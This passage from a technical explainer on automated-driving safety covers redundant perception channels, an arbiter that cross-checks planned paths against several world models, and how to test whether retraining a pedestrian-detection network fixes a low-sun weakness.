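A monitor can warn that the object list may be wrong but cannot add a missing pedestrian, which a different sensor can detect. In a Mobileye design described by Fu and colleagues, one channel uses only cameras and the other only radars and lidars, and each builds its own picture of the surroundings. Low sun would affect the radar much less than the cameras, but a trigger that affects both channels would still be dangerous.

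The Safety Shell by Hanselaar and colleagues goes further by running several complete driving systems, or channels, side by side. Each has a world model, which records the surrounding objects and predicts their movements, and a planner that chooses a path. A program called the arbiter checks every planned path against every world model. If channel 1 misses the pedestrian, its path looks clear in its own world model but runs through the pedestrian in channel 2's.

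For each path, the arbiter adds up the probability of each harmful event multiplied by its severity. If this risk exceeds a threshold, the arbiter calculates how long the car can stay on the path and still escape by emergency braking. It then follows three rules:

- It uses the preferred channel as long as that channel's path is safe and comfortable.
- If danger lies ahead, it switches to another safe channel once the remaining time falls to a limit set for that channel.
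- If almost no time is left and no channel has a safe path, it brakes hard.

In one simulated run, a pedestrian was about to cross, but channel 1 placed them well away from the road. The arbiter had 1.6 seconds left, and the limit for channel 2 was 1.5 seconds, so it waited. A tenth of a second later, channel 1 was still wrong, so the arbiter switched. The wait lets a channel recover from a brief error without making the car change its plan.

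Different parts of the Safety Shell deal with different insufficiencies. Other world models can reveal an object that one channel has missed, another planner can replace a dangerous path, and emergency braking covers cases in which no channel has a safe plan. A simple monitor that checks the planner against the world model that the planner uses cannot detect a pedestrian missing from that model. The Safety Shell does not cover broken brakes.

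Hanselaar and colleagues simulated these errors at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. When they removed a pedestrian or a vehicle from some of the world models for the whole run, the share of runs with a collision was:

| Object missing from | Single channel | Safety Shell with two channels | Safety Shell with three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Channels 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

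The zeros depend on the set-up, in which the researchers chose which channels would miss the object and left the others with an accurate view. The results show that the arbiter can use a correct world model when one exists, but not how often one would exist in real glare. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are or how much their unknown insufficiencies overlap.

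The Safety Shell's clearer advantage is that the car can keep driving. When only channel 1 missed the object, both the Safety Shell and a simpler design with a monitor and an emergency brake avoided every collision, but the Safety Shell always completed the journey and the simpler design never did. When channel 2 reported a pedestrian who was not in the lane, the simpler design braked at 8 m/s² and the Safety Shell at 0.2 m/s².

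Fu and colleagues generalise the idea in a design pattern called Daruma, which combines such cross-checks with ordinary fault detection. They advise against a simple majority vote, illustrating the problem with a case in which two of three channels plan to drive on and only one plans to stop for a child.

They also tested whether real driving systems differ in their weaknesses. They ran Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot through the same simulated traffic and counted 42 output insufficiencies. Apollo missed 2 objects, Autoware.Auto 4 and openpilot 17. In one scene, Apollo detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto had tracked the same cyclist from the crossroads. A less capable channel can therefore help a better one. Every run had clear weather and good light, so the experiment did not test the effect of low sun.

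### Did the measure work against this deficiency?

A lower average miss rate is not enough to show that the developers have dealt with the dark coat. Suppose they test two new versions of the network on the 32,500 pedestrians from the earlier example:

| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed by old network | Missed by version A | Missed by version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20,000 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
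| Dark clothing alone | 8,000 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Low sun alone | 4,000 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Both | 500 | 90 | 88 | 20 |
| **All** | 32,500 | 310 (0.95%) | 218 (0.67%) | 240 (0.74%) |

Version A has the better average but still misses nearly 18% of dark-clothed pedestrians in low sun. Version B reduces the deficiency, missing 4% of them. A manufacturer might still prefer A if a radar already detected the pedestrians A misses, but the manufacturer could not claim that retraining had solved the problem.

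The developers need to confirm the result on new streets, days and people, because they may have chosen version B for its score on these pictures. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate under the trigger is below 2%, they need 149 independent approaches with no misses. If the network misses one pedestrian, they need about 240 approaches in total. They also need a control version with the same amount of unrelated extra training, as in the tests for finding the weakness.

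The other two kinds of measure call for different evidence:

| Measure | What to count in staged low-sun approaches | What to count elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the trigger | How often the car recognises the low sun and finishes its response in time | How often it restricts itself without need |
| Monitor | How many of the network's misses it flags while the car can still stop | How many correct outputs it flags |
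| Second sensor | How many of the people missed by the network it detects in time | How often it causes needless braking |

The counts for the monitor and the second sensor have to start from the pedestrians whom the network misses. A radar that detects 99% of all pedestrians might detect only 70% of these, for example if they are mostly far away. A correct alarm can also come too late to prevent the collision, as it does at the 25th picture when the speed is 50 km/h and the distance is 40 metres.

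Testing continues after the car goes on sale, because ISO 21448 requires developers to monitor risks in the field. If the manufacturer has restricted the function in low sun, reports of missed pedestrians will fall simply because the function is active less often in that light. The developers therefore have to divide the misses by the number of pedestrians encountered in low sun while the function was active, not by the total distance driven.
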